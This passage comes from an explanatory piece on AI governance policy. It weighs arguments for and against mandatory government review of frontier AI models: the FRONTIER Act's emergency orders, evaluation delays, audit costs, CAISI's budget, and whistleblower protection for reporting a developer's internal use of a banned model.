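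Hyperdimensional's essay opposes government standards for these models. It argues that officials don't know enough to write good rules, and that trying would probably make safety practices worse. It proposes that private organisations instead check whether developers keep their own promises, perhaps because an insurer demands it. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but he thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify acting anyway.

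The Fable 5 episode partly supports both sides. It shows that a government can stop a model quickly and that it may do so on thin evidence. A formal process with time limits and a court would make a repeat less likely, but it would not prevent a determined administration from misusing the power. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still find other grounds.

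Critics also worry about delay. Frontier models appear every few months, while Sexton notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. AEF-1 suggests a minimum of 20 business days for many evaluations, which would add about a month if the evaluators started only when the model was finished, but much less if they had been testing checkpoints during training. A month's delay would hurt a developer more if it came before internal use, because researchers would have to keep using an older model while their rivals used new ones.

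Mandatory review could also favour large firms that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Hyperdimensional warns that the cost could keep new companies out, and that established developers and their verifiers might lobby together for rules that exclude them. The direct cost looks manageable under the FRONTIER Act. Brundage and colleagues tentatively estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. A company that barely counted as large under the Act would spend over $300 million a year on AI development, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to that spending. Delays and demands on senior engineers' time could hurt a small developer much more than the fee.

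The government's lack of capacity is a more immediate problem. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton thinks is too small for it to assess models reliably and systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year. Hatheway adds that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If review became mandatory before CAISI had more staff, CAISI would have to choose between delaying safe models and approving models it had barely examined. Private verifiers would do some of the reviews, but the government would still have to license them and judge their warnings.

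Most of this dispute concerns public release, where a ban is easy to check because customers notice when a model disappears. Nobody outside the company would notice if it kept using a banned model internally. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about such violations, so they consider whistleblower protection essential. An embedded evaluator with access to usage logs could provide this information more systematically, provided the developer could not end that access as soon as the ban was ordered.
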